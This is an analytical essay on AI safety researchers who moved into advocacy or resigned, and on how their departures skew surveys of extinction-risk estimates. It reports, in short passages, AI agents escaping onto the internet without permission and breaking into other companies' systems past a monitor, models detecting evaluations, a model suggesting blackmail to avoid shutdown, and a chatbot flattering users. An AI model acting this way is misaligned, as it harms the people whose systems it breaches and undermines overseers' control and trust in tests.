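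MIRI answered part of this by starting a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and aimed to have five to eight members by the end of 2024. The team examined weaknesses in companies' voluntary safety policies, advised government bodies on standards, and studied how countries could check that others were obeying an agreement on AI. This was close to the research she had asked for. But MIRI did not change its order of priorities, and its alignment research shrank. In June 2024, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team was leaving to work independently. That December, an employee told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

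Her forecast about regulation has held up fairly well so far. In April 2026, more than two years after the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders said at an online forum he held on the threat from AI that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate, as quoted in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). It is harder to tell whether her own plan would have done better. In June Anthropic, the kind of organisation she wanted to influence, shifted its position and wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. But technical arguments, public pressure and the company's own experience with its systems could all have contributed to that shift.

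The governance team is hard to classify when counting departures from technical work. Its members want a halt, and much of their work is policy, but they also write about technology for monitoring computer chips. In 2026 they had six papers accepted for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. A survey of everyone who presented there would probably include them, but one limited to people who try to make AI systems themselves safe might not.

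### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them part by part, so developers can't simply choose what a system will want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that once a system is more capable than people, its goals will determine what happens to humanity. They conclude that countries have to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and MIRI's governance team drafted a sample treaty to show how countries might do so.

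The book became a bestseller. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, listed admirers including the actress Whoopi Goldberg, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress that January. MIRI also reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. These reports come from people with an interest in the book's success, and politicians tend to be polite to authors they meet, but few books about AI alignment have received any attention in Congress.

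Clara Collier reviewed the book critically for *Asterisk Magazine*. She wrote that in 2008 Yudkowsky imagined AI as hand-written programs and doubted that neural networks would get far. The book is about neural networks but reaches the same conclusions. She thought the change should have affected the conclusions, since today's most advanced systems learn from human writing and might pick up human values from it. A commenter under *MIRI 2024 communications strategy* had already used Yudkowsky's record against the campaign, complaining that he had expected a small group to write a program that improved itself and had repeatedly played down the importance of computing power.

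A MIRI employee, speaking personally, answered that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. He said any system powerful enough to end wars or settle other planets would be extremely hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody had designed it in detail. He compared the situation to a chess game against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, because people can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

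The Stockfish comparison is a good answer to the complaint that MIRI wrongly guessed which methods would lead to superintelligence, because such mistakes do not refute a claim about what a superintelligence would do. It is less useful against Collier, because Stockfish is designed to be an opponent, and the dispute is over whether a superintelligence trained on human writing would be one. Another forum user made the related objection that an AI could win, in the sense of becoming the most powerful thing on Earth, and then reach a settlement with people, or that it might have no goals of its own and remain a tool. To rule out these possibilities, MIRI needs the more detailed argument about how training shapes a system's goals.

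Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the book for its lack of empirical evidence. They wrote it for the website of their AI company, Mechanize, and acknowledged that critics accused their own work of endangering the world. One defender replied that an argument about a future technology can be sound before anyone can test it. Yudkowsky and colleagues have since pointed to OpenAI's agents, which got onto the internet without permission in the summer of 2026 and broke into other companies' systems. This makes it hard to maintain that AI systems will only do what their developers want, but it does not show whether a far more capable system would kill everyone, as the book's title states without qualification.

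### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI's view of the danger has hardly changed. In *The Problem*, a 2024 statement that MIRI revised at the end of 2025, its research scientists expected "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. They would not rule out that this could happen within a year or two.

The campaign has grown well beyond Duleba's plan. By June 2026 MIRI was running a daily news service, AI StopWatch, which also covers jobs, robots and privacy in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will go on to read about extinction. It had asked the United States to lead a global halt in an article in the Washington newspaper *The Hill*, and it was urging its supporters to contact their representatives. It also gave the time and place of a protest march in San Francisco in its newsletter. That autumn MIRI issued a policy statement by Aaron Scher of the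 governance team, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on behalf of the institute.

In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign, *Do not accept*, with a short film and a website styled like the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. According to the site, the public has been signed up for AI systems that are already escaping control and that their makers don't understand. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) reported plans to show the film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, but thought it would persuade few people who were new to the subject. rcc argued that viewers already know extinction would be bad, and that the film gives them no reason to think superintelligence would cause it. Someone else replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might kill everyone. The two disagreed about what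 the public already believes, a question that had also delayed MIRI's writers in 2024.

A harsher criticism dates from the original announcement. Most commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum approved of it, but one objected that the people applauding had no political power, while some of them might have been useful in solving the technical problem. This commenter wrote that MIRI would probably win little influence and would put people off research.

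Bourgon had already conceded much of the first part in his post, since he thought the policy work would probably fail. He added that even a failed push for a halt could make it easier to pass stronger laws after an AI disaster that people survived. The sympathetic members of Congress, the Sanders forum and the attention to the book suggest that MIRI has more political influence than the critic expected, though it has not obtained the agreement it wants.

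The second part matters more for surveys of researchers. MIRI said that it would keep supporting some alignment research and that giving up would be a mistake, but that such research was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments intervened. Its two best-known members also thought that people of present-day intelligence should not attempt it. A student who believed all this would have good reason to choose campaigning over a doctorate in machine learning, and the surveys would miss another very high p(doom) estimate. The campaign may also frighten other students into the field, as Yudkowsky's 2022 post apparently did. Nobody seems to have counted either group.

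## Researchers who founded campaigns: David Krueger, Vael Gates and others

David Krueger agrees with MIRI that governments have to stop the development of more powerful AI, but he still has an academic research post as an assistant professor at the University of Montreal. He is also a member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns to end the race to superintelligence. His case makes it unclear whether moving into advocacy means leaving technical research.

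### From Cambridge to Evitable

Krueger told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he used to think AI was centuries away. In 2012 he heard about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's systems, and realised that superintelligence might arrive in his lifetime. He had read arguments online that it could kill everyone, and thought the leading AI experts might be able to tell him why he shouldn't worry. He went into the field and found that nobody there had good counterarguments.

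Krueger trained in Montreal from 2013 to 2021 and became a professor at Cambridge. According to *David Krueger on AI alignment in academia and coordination*, his group there worked on aligning deep learning systems, but he had no research agenda of his own and tried to help his seven PhD students pursue theirs. In 2023 he initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

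Krueger had hoped governments would react more strongly. In 2023 he became a research director in the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He left in early 2024, after about six months. The job prevented him from continuing his public outreach, and he thought the institute's technical research and safety testing were inadequate and would give people "false assurances". He remained an academic and kept publishing technical papers, so he did not leave research when he left the institute.

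Krueger told Mattila that on the current trajectory the end of humanity is "more likely than not". He also thought there was a good chance that things would turn out okay or even great, so he is probably much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. His estimate assumes that the world doesn't change course. Someone who put the risk at 60% without a halt and 10% with one, and gave a halt a 25% chance, would have an overall p(doom) of 47.5%. A survey could record that person's estimate as slightly below half or clearly above it, depending on the question's wording.

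### Why Krueger thinks research will not be enough

Krueger considers alignment, safety testing and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) unsolved. Researchers, himself included, have worked on these problems for over a decade without producing a plan they could carry out in a known amount of time, even with an infinite budget. He told Mattila that nobody knows how hard the problems are, and that they could take decades to solve or have no solution for the kind of systems companies now build.

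Krueger (2026) went further in *Rogue AI is already here*, an opinion article for *Fortune*, writing that people should not expect any amount of investment to solve the problems in the foreseeable future. Ngo's complaint about overconfident pessimists applies more to this article than to the interviews. But Krueger's case for a halt doesn't need that much confidence, because he expects superhuman AI within about four years and nobody knows whether a solution will be ready by then.

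He also wrote that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This is too strong for some tests. Suppose a new system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and never fails a safe one. If the system passes, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 17%. That is evidence of safety, though the remaining risk is far higher than people would accept on a flight. But if a dangerous system can recognise the test and behave well until it is over, it will pass as often as a safe one, and the probability will stay at 50%. Krueger told Mattila that Anthropic had been pretty sure its latest models detected when it was testing them.

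In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger called the difficulty of telling whether a system is trustworthy "the assurance problem", and suggested that it may be much harder than alignment. Developers can't look up what goals a model has ended up with after training. He wrote that when a company calls its model aligned, its researchers only mean that the model seems aligned to them. A company could therefore align a model without being able to prove it, or fail to align it without noticing.

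Krueger thinks humanity could lose control even if researchers solved both problems. He helped write a paper on what he calls gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments currently serve human interests to some extent because they need humans to run them. If AI makes better business decisions than people do, a company that keeps human managers will lose money to one that doesn't, and its shareholders may sue. Even if each AI system does exactly what its company wants, which is to make a profit, the economy as a whole could stop serving people. In *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023), an earlier talk to other safety researchers, he had similarly argued that no single developer has enough reason to pay for safety, because it is expensive and everyone benefits from it.

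This separates Krueger from most of the pessimists at MIRI, who worry mainly about a superintelligence whose goals nobody intended. A technical breakthrough on alignment would remove much of their reason for wanting a halt, but only part of his.

### Getting rid of AI chips

In April 2026 Krueger published *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, assuring readers that it was not an April Fool's joke. He proposed that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

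The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make such chips. According to Krueger, TSMC in Taiwan is effectively the only manufacturer of the most advanced ones, and its nearest competitors, Samsung and Intel, may be a few years behind. The extreme ultraviolet machines TSMC needs to print circuits for advanced chips come only from the Dutch company ASML, which uses lenses from the German company Zeiss. Most of the finished chips are in data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling.

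Krueger wants the United States and China to agree to shut down the chip industry and to let countries check on each other, which he thinks might be enough to bring other countries along. Governments could buy out the companies and pay well above the market price for chips people hand in. They might also need to watch the industry's former employees in case some of them started again in secret. Consumers would keep their phones and laptops, which he says have not improved much recently anyway.

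He prefers this to controlling how people use AI because he thinks such controls would lead to mass surveillance. When Mattila suggested a law requiring a human to approve important decisions, Krueger replied that AI is software people can run on their own computers, and that freely available versions of the most powerful systems will appear within roughly a year. To enforce the law, a government would have to monitor everyone's computer, which is much harder than monitoring a few factories. He also argued that the plan will become harder to carry out as chips spread and chipmaking improves. A government that waits for a disaster might resort to bombing data centres.

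Mattila objected that the proposal would give governments extraordinary power over private companies and information, and he thought anyone asking for this should first show that extinction is plausible. Krueger's plan involves less surveillance than policing every computer, but the inspections would have to continue for as long as the halt did. Dismantling an industry is also a drastic step for anyone who puts the risk at 1%, though it makes more sense to someone who puts it above 50%.

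The larger difficulty is getting governments to agree. In *AI is not inevitable*, his founding statement for Evitable, Krueger compared the plan to limits on nuclear weapons. He argued that there could be much more political will to stop superintelligence, because it doesn't exist yet and no country would have to give it up. But countries negotiated those limits after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and many politicians are not sure that superintelligence is dangerous. Krueger didn't know whether his plan was the best one, but he hadn't heard a better one.

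### Has Krueger left technical research?

Krueger is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students, according to his biography in *Fortune*. Campaigning seems to be his main work, at least for this year. But he has not resigned, and his Mila staff profile, *David Scott Krueger*, still describes him as working on extinction risk through both technical research and advocacy.

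It is less clear whether he still supervises anyone. An earlier version of the Mila profile listed a PhD student and a collaborating researcher, and a professor on leave can go on advising existing students. His publications don't settle the question. In the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, the author page *David Krueger* lists a 2025 paper on a method for finding what a neural network has learned. Mila (2026) published a list of its researchers' papers at a major machine learning conference that April, and his name isn't on it. This is weak evidence that he has stopped, because many active researchers have no paper at a given conference and most of the work for that one predates his leave.

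Krueger has therefore left technical work for a year, perhaps longer, but surveys may still include him. His 2025 paper would qualify him for a survey of people who published safety papers in the previous two or three years, and a survey of everyone on a university's list of AI faculty would also reach him. He might never be missing from the surveys if he returns to Montreal in 2027 and publishes again; otherwise, some will stop including him several years after he left research. Exit selection can thus take a while to affect the data, and a 2026 survey may still include pessimists who had already moved to campaigning.

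Krueger's leave also affects who enters the field, because a student who would have joined his group this year has to find another supervisor or do something else. He did much of his research by helping students with theirs, so this may be the larger loss.

### Vael Gates and Humans in Control

In January 2026 Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, which organises volunteers across the United States to demand safeguards on AI. On 10 August Jon Warnow replaced Gates as executive director. In its announcement, Humans in Control said Gates had started the group because grassroots advocacy seemed to be an important gap. It did not describe Gates's previous career or give a risk estimate, so the case is not evidence that a technical researcher with a high p(doom) left the field.

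Gates's case illustrates how briefly a founder may stay in campaigning. Warnow co-founded the climate group 350.org and has worked on congressional and presidential campaigns. Humans in Control judged that he was better suited than Gates to running a grassroots organisation over several years, and that Gates would look for a role that made better use of their strengths. If researchers who start campaigns often hand them over to professional organisers, some may return to research within a year or two, and counts of departures should allow for that.

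Humans in Control works on a longer timetable than Evitable. It is recruiting volunteers in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, because candidates who have not settled their position on AI may be easier to influence. Paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit and lead their own teams. The group's immediate goal is for the next president to take meaningful action on AI safeguards in early 2029.

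The long-term goal is an international agreement that would forbid any company or country to develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Technical safety researchers would have to produce that evidence, so they would be needed even if the campaign succeeded completely. Krueger's plan would also need them, since he wants to use a halt to work out the technical and social questions properly. Both campaigns see a use for technical research, but Krueger objects to relying on it while companies race each other.

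The group has formed volunteer teams and given presentations in several states, but thinks it is too early to say whether the volunteers will stay or build teams that can manage without close direction from staff.

### What the campaigns have achieved

On its fundraising page, Evitable said it aimed to make the November 2026 US midterms a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue. This was ambitious for a new organisation that Krueger was funding himself, with another $40,000 tentatively promised by donors. So far it has mostly achieved publicity. One donor cited opinion articles in *USA Today* and the *Guardian*, and the *Fortune* article followed in March. That August, Krueger called for a halt in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). He also appeared twice before the Canadian parliament in early 2026.

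On 21 March Krueger spoke at a march in San Francisco past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The march's demand, which Trazzi (2026) had announced in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, was that the companies' chief executives say whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. In *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, Krueger put the turnout at roughly 150. He noticed that almost everyone had come because they knew someone else who was going, and that most already believed AI was quite likely to kill everyone. The march ended in a park where hundreds of other people were spending their Saturday, and Krueger wondered how to get people like them to join in.

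Six months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. In *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported that Krueger welcomed these calls but thought the plans did not go far enough or fast enough, and wanted an immediate and indefinite international moratorium. Amodei's proposal went some way towards what the marchers had asked for, though it did not commit companies to stopping, and there is little reason to credit a march of 150 people for it.

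ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has reached far more people by paying established video makers than through its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the channel's videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* had 1.8 million.

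View counts are a poor measure of persuasion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* video, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us.

Competition for attention also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and it went on to get 10 million views. Evitable listed misleading people and inflaming partisan feeling among the ways its own work could do harm, and promised to avoid hyperbolic language. Krueger wrote in *Fortune*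 about a "Terminator-style scenario" and prosecuting AI developers for endangerment, which suggests that this promise will be hard to keep.

### Does campaigning waste technical skill?

Campaigns need organisers, publicists and people who are good on television, and most of them don't need to understand machine learning. Few people can do original research on neural networks or teach others to do it. By this argument, a field short of such researchers should keep them in technical work and hire other people to run campaigns. Humans in Control's choice of Warnow gives the argument some support.

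Krueger's closest answer is in his founding statement, where he wrote that the barriers to a halt are "political, not technical". On its fundraising page, Evitable argues more directly that most current safety work is unlikely to be enough if alignment is hard, or if disaster comes by another route such as gradual disempowerment, so another researcher would add little in those cases. This answer depends on his view of the problem. If alignment is only moderately difficult, a few more good researchers could matter a great deal, and taking them away from technical work would do the most harm.

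Evitable also lists its founder's credentials among its advantages. A publicist can write the same article, but she can't tell a parliamentary committee that she has worked on the problem for a decade and doesn't know how to solve it. That makes a technical career useful in a campaign, at least for the first few researchers who switch. The fiftieth professor to call for a halt would probably add less to the campaign than the first, though their leaving research would set the field back about as much.

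Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote about playing to your outs in 2022, gave a different answer in the Inquirer's report. He left Anthropic that year and founded Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studied how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later, he decided that such research had become plentiful and that the field needed people to explain it to the public. This is reasonable for demonstrations of AI misbehaving, since one more example may change few minds, but it doesn't show that there is plenty of research on how to make AI systems safe, which is the work the objection is about.

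A researcher doesn't necessarily have to choose between research and campaigning. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement, probably his most widely noticed work, while he was a professor at Cambridge with a research group. Gathering signatures for one sentence takes less time than running an organisation, but some research jobs don't allow even that. At the UK institute, he couldn't both do technical work and speak freely about the danger.

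## Resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

Employees of AI companies also find it hard to speak freely about the danger, and since 2024 several have resigned and then spoken publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo and David Robinson left OpenAI, and Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Only Sharma was a technical safety researcher when he resigned, and he wrote less about AI risk than any of the others.

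| | Job when he left | Date | Own risk estimate | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher, OpenAI | April 2024 | 70% | Forecasting, including "AI 2027" |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | February 2026 | None in his letter | Planned to write and study poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | September 2026 | No figure in his posts | Interviews and an appeal to other researchers |
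| David Robinson | Head of transparency work on the safety team, OpenAI | By early October 2026 | No figure in his essay | Essay and interviews |

Asking people what would have made them stay can help distinguish their reasons for leaving. Someone who distrusts their employer would do the same work at a company they trusted. Someone with a moral objection to the race for superintelligence would refuse to help any company in it, even if its safety research was going well. Someone who thinks alignment is hopeless would turn down a safety job even at a university with unlimited money. Hopelessness matters most for exit selection because people who feel it wouldn't take another technical safety job.

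### Daniel Kokotajlo and the OpenAI safety staff

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance, or how companies and governments should handle powerful AI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his account of the plan at that time, in which AI companies would test for long-term risks and promise in advance how they would react if a system crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to put safeguards on the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo called this a betrayal of the plan.

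By then Kokotajlo had been gone for four months. He had started to worry about the company's culture before November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. Three directors who focused on safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal," Kokotajlo told Goldman. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. He thought OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for it.

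These are complaints about OpenAI, and a better-run company could in principle have addressed them. But *The New York Times* reported in June 2024 that he also put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Ruth and Owen, the two imaginary researchers, gave a similar estimate of 80% but disagreed about whether research could reduce the danger, so his figure alone doesn't show what he thought of alignment research.

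Kokotajlo later founded a forecasting nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of the next few years. In it, an American company automates its own AI research, and its systems improve until they are far more capable than people. "AI 2027" has two endings. In one, the company sees signs that its system is misaligned but carries on because a Chinese competitor is close behind, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control.

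The second ending requires alignment research to succeed once the company gives it time. "AI 2027" doesn't present this ending as likely or recommend everything in it, but describes it in detail as a plausible outcome. Kokotajlo therefore seems very worried, but he doesn't seem to consider the technical problem hopeless.

Kokotajlo also told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He said nobody had coordinated this and that it was "people sort of individually giving up".

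The people Kokotajlo described as "giving up" seem to have given up on OpenAI rather than despaired about alignment. He said the company was moving towards commercial products and marginalising people whose main concern was AGI safety. He admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons, and only suspected that most of them shared his view of the company.

The figures are also approximate and come from one former employee. If OpenAI hired any safety researchers during the year, more than 14 must have left. But some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and it isn't clear how he counted them.

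### Safety researchers who changed employers

The most prominent researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 continued safety research elsewhere. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Both resigned in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead similar research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him there in August and said he wanted to focus more on alignment. Sutskever's new work is harder to classify because the company he started, Safe Superintelligence, intends to build superintelligence and make it safe at the same time.

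*Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's main accusation. In a thread quoted by Lawfare, he had also complained that his team was "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. This complaint implies that he thought the research was worth doing, and his next job confirms it.

William Saunders, another member of the Superalignment team, told a podcast that he had not wanted to work for "the Titanic of AI". Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* reports that he had concluded OpenAI was neglecting safety in pursuit of profit, which is again distrust of an employer. Saunders and Kokotajlo later wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that OpenAI's objections to the bill did not seem to be in good faith.

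OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It had set up a safety and security committee in May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. None of this addresses Leike's complaint about how the company allocated computing power.

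A survey of the whole field can still reach people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Goldman reported that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left, but the field as a whole lost far fewer people.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma's case looks more like a real loss to the field. He joined Anthropic after finishing a PhD and led its safeguards research team from the team's formation in early 2025. He announced his resignation in a letter to colleagues, which he also posted on X, and his last day was 9 February 2026. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reprinted the letter.

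Headlines quoted Sharma's sentence "The world is in peril." He then said that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises. He gave no probability for any of them and didn't mention extinction or superintelligence.

He didn't mention alignment either, and he expressed no opinion on whether anyone could solve AI safety's technical problems. His account of his own research was cheerful and, read alone, would suggest that technical safety work was going well. He said he had "achieved what [he] wanted to here", including an explanation of why chatbots flatter their users, defences against people using AI to make biological weapons, which he said were in use, and one of the first AI safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use).

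He came closest to a general claim about AI when he wrote that humanity was approaching a threshold where its wisdom must grow as fast as its power to affect the world. Someone could believe this whether they thought alignment was impossible or easy. An AI system that did what its owner intended would still be dangerous if the owner was foolish or tyrannical, and better alignment research would not make the owner wiser.

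For his last project at Anthropic, Sharma and his co-authors analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, to study its effect on people's independence. They found cases where Claude confirmed users' belief that others were persecuting them, passed moral judgement on people in users' lives, and wrote personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. In the letter, he said the project was about how AI assistants "could make us less human". This worry is also very different from the fear that a superintelligence will escape human control, and it does not obviously count towards anyone's p(doom).

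He did complain that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that Anthropic's staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But he said he had seen the same thing in himself and throughout society, and he gave no example of anything the company had done wrong. He also praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. His criticism is milder than what Leike wrote about OpenAI, and closer to personal moral unease than to distrust of one employer.

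Much of the letter is about what Sharma hoped to do instead, which was to take a poetry degree, write, and do more coaching and community work. He wanted to place "poetic truth alongside scientific truth" as an equally valid way of knowing. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and thought Sharma's plans had little to do with the industry he was leaving. Sharma wrote that he did not know what would come next, then posted that he would move back to Britain and become invisible for a while.

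He is the clearest public example of a safety researcher withdrawing, but he may well not have left out of despair about the technical problem. If he stays away, surveys will no longer include his risk estimate, which nobody outside his circle knows. Someone with his stated reasons could have a p(doom) of 5%, and his departure would then raise the field's average slightly.

Another Anthropic safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left at about the same time. His announcement was more explicitly alarmed about AI than Sharma's letter, warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and saying there was a lot of work to do in little time. Unlike Sharma, he stayed in safety work, becoming head of preparedness at OpenAI, a job that deals with catastrophic risks. Hawley listed both men among that winter's notable departures from Anthropic, along with two researchers who wanted to "start something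 new".

### Jacob Coxon's warning

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. Pretraining is capability research, which makes AI more powerful.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he worked at OpenAI from July 2023 until he moved to Anthropic in July 2026, so he spent nearly all of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. The headline on one report instead gave him three years at Anthropic. The difference matters for judging his evidence, because he had much longer to observe OpenAI's habits than Anthropic's.

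Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic did understand, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first despite the risk. His objection was partly distrust but mostly moral. Better safety procedures at Anthropic would not have satisfied him, because he objected to the race itself.

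His best-known claim was that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. It was about what his colleagues believed, and he did not give his own probability. "Could" is also broad enough that someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both sincerely use it.

He did not write that alignment was hopeless, either. He asked other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", which suggests he thought such an understanding might be possible. He also thought preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. A temporary ban makes most sense to someone who expects people to use the extra time well, for example on safety research.

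Coxon resigned without discussing whether alignment was solvable. Within a few hours his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, made a blunter statement. He replied that Coxon was correct, and that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, and said he believed it was trying its best.

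Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press' request for comment for *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), quoted him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and noted that he then published a plan to keep building. Amodei could agree about the danger and still build because, as Coxon had described, Anthropic's leaders think someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first.

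Coxon gave interviews on the day he resigned, and he gave up his Anthropic shares, so he had no obvious financial motive. Forlini (2026) praised him for this in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, but complained that he had offered no documents, no examples of negligence and no proposal for a law. The complaint is fair, since Coxon wanted to change policy, but it counts for less against his account of what people at the companies believe, because Hubinger and another Anthropic employee publicly agreed with him.

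Coxon was worried about AI, but he worked in capability research, so his departure does not change the average p(doom) of safety researchers. It would affect a survey of AI researchers in general if the survey reached people like him. If he now takes up safety research, he will probably raise the average among safety researchers, given how he writes about the danger.

### David Robinson and the safety reports

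David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in an essay that *The Atlantic* published on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major launches. These reports describe what a new model can do and what might go wrong. He also led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks.

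Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) described him as a conduit between the teams that build the models and the informed public, not a programmer or data scientist. He joined in 2023 with doubts about the people who warn of catastrophe, but by the time he left, he was no longer sure they were wrong.

Most of the pessimists in earlier cases were alarmed before they started. Robinson became more worried at work, so the tendency of worried people to enter the field can't explain his concern. But "can't be sure they are wrong" is compatible with a p(doom) of a few per cent, and he may well have been less pessimistic than the average safety researcher when he left.

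Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. That summer OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a Chinese account of the essay, 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the company strengthened its defences, but they soon failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

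A safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don’t know how – but other people do."

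One weakness of the comparison is that engineers learned to make aircraft safe over many decades, often from crashes. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also does research at OpenAI, replied that aviation had changed slowly enough to learn this way, but that AI is changing too fast. This makes Robinson's remedy harder to copy, though it hardly supports OpenAI's habit of learning from its failures.

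Robinson called the industry's measures of AI systems' alignment with human values "coarse", and he doubted that a model that scored well on a safety test would behave well elsewhere, since it might recognise the test. He wanted more technical research. Before building much more capable models, he said, companies should develop new science so that they can be confident a model will act safely when nobody is watching.

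He also considered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time to consider such changes, and he concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company. He was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency on 10 September, so he either decided to leave quickly or kept hiring for his team while he was thinking of leaving it.

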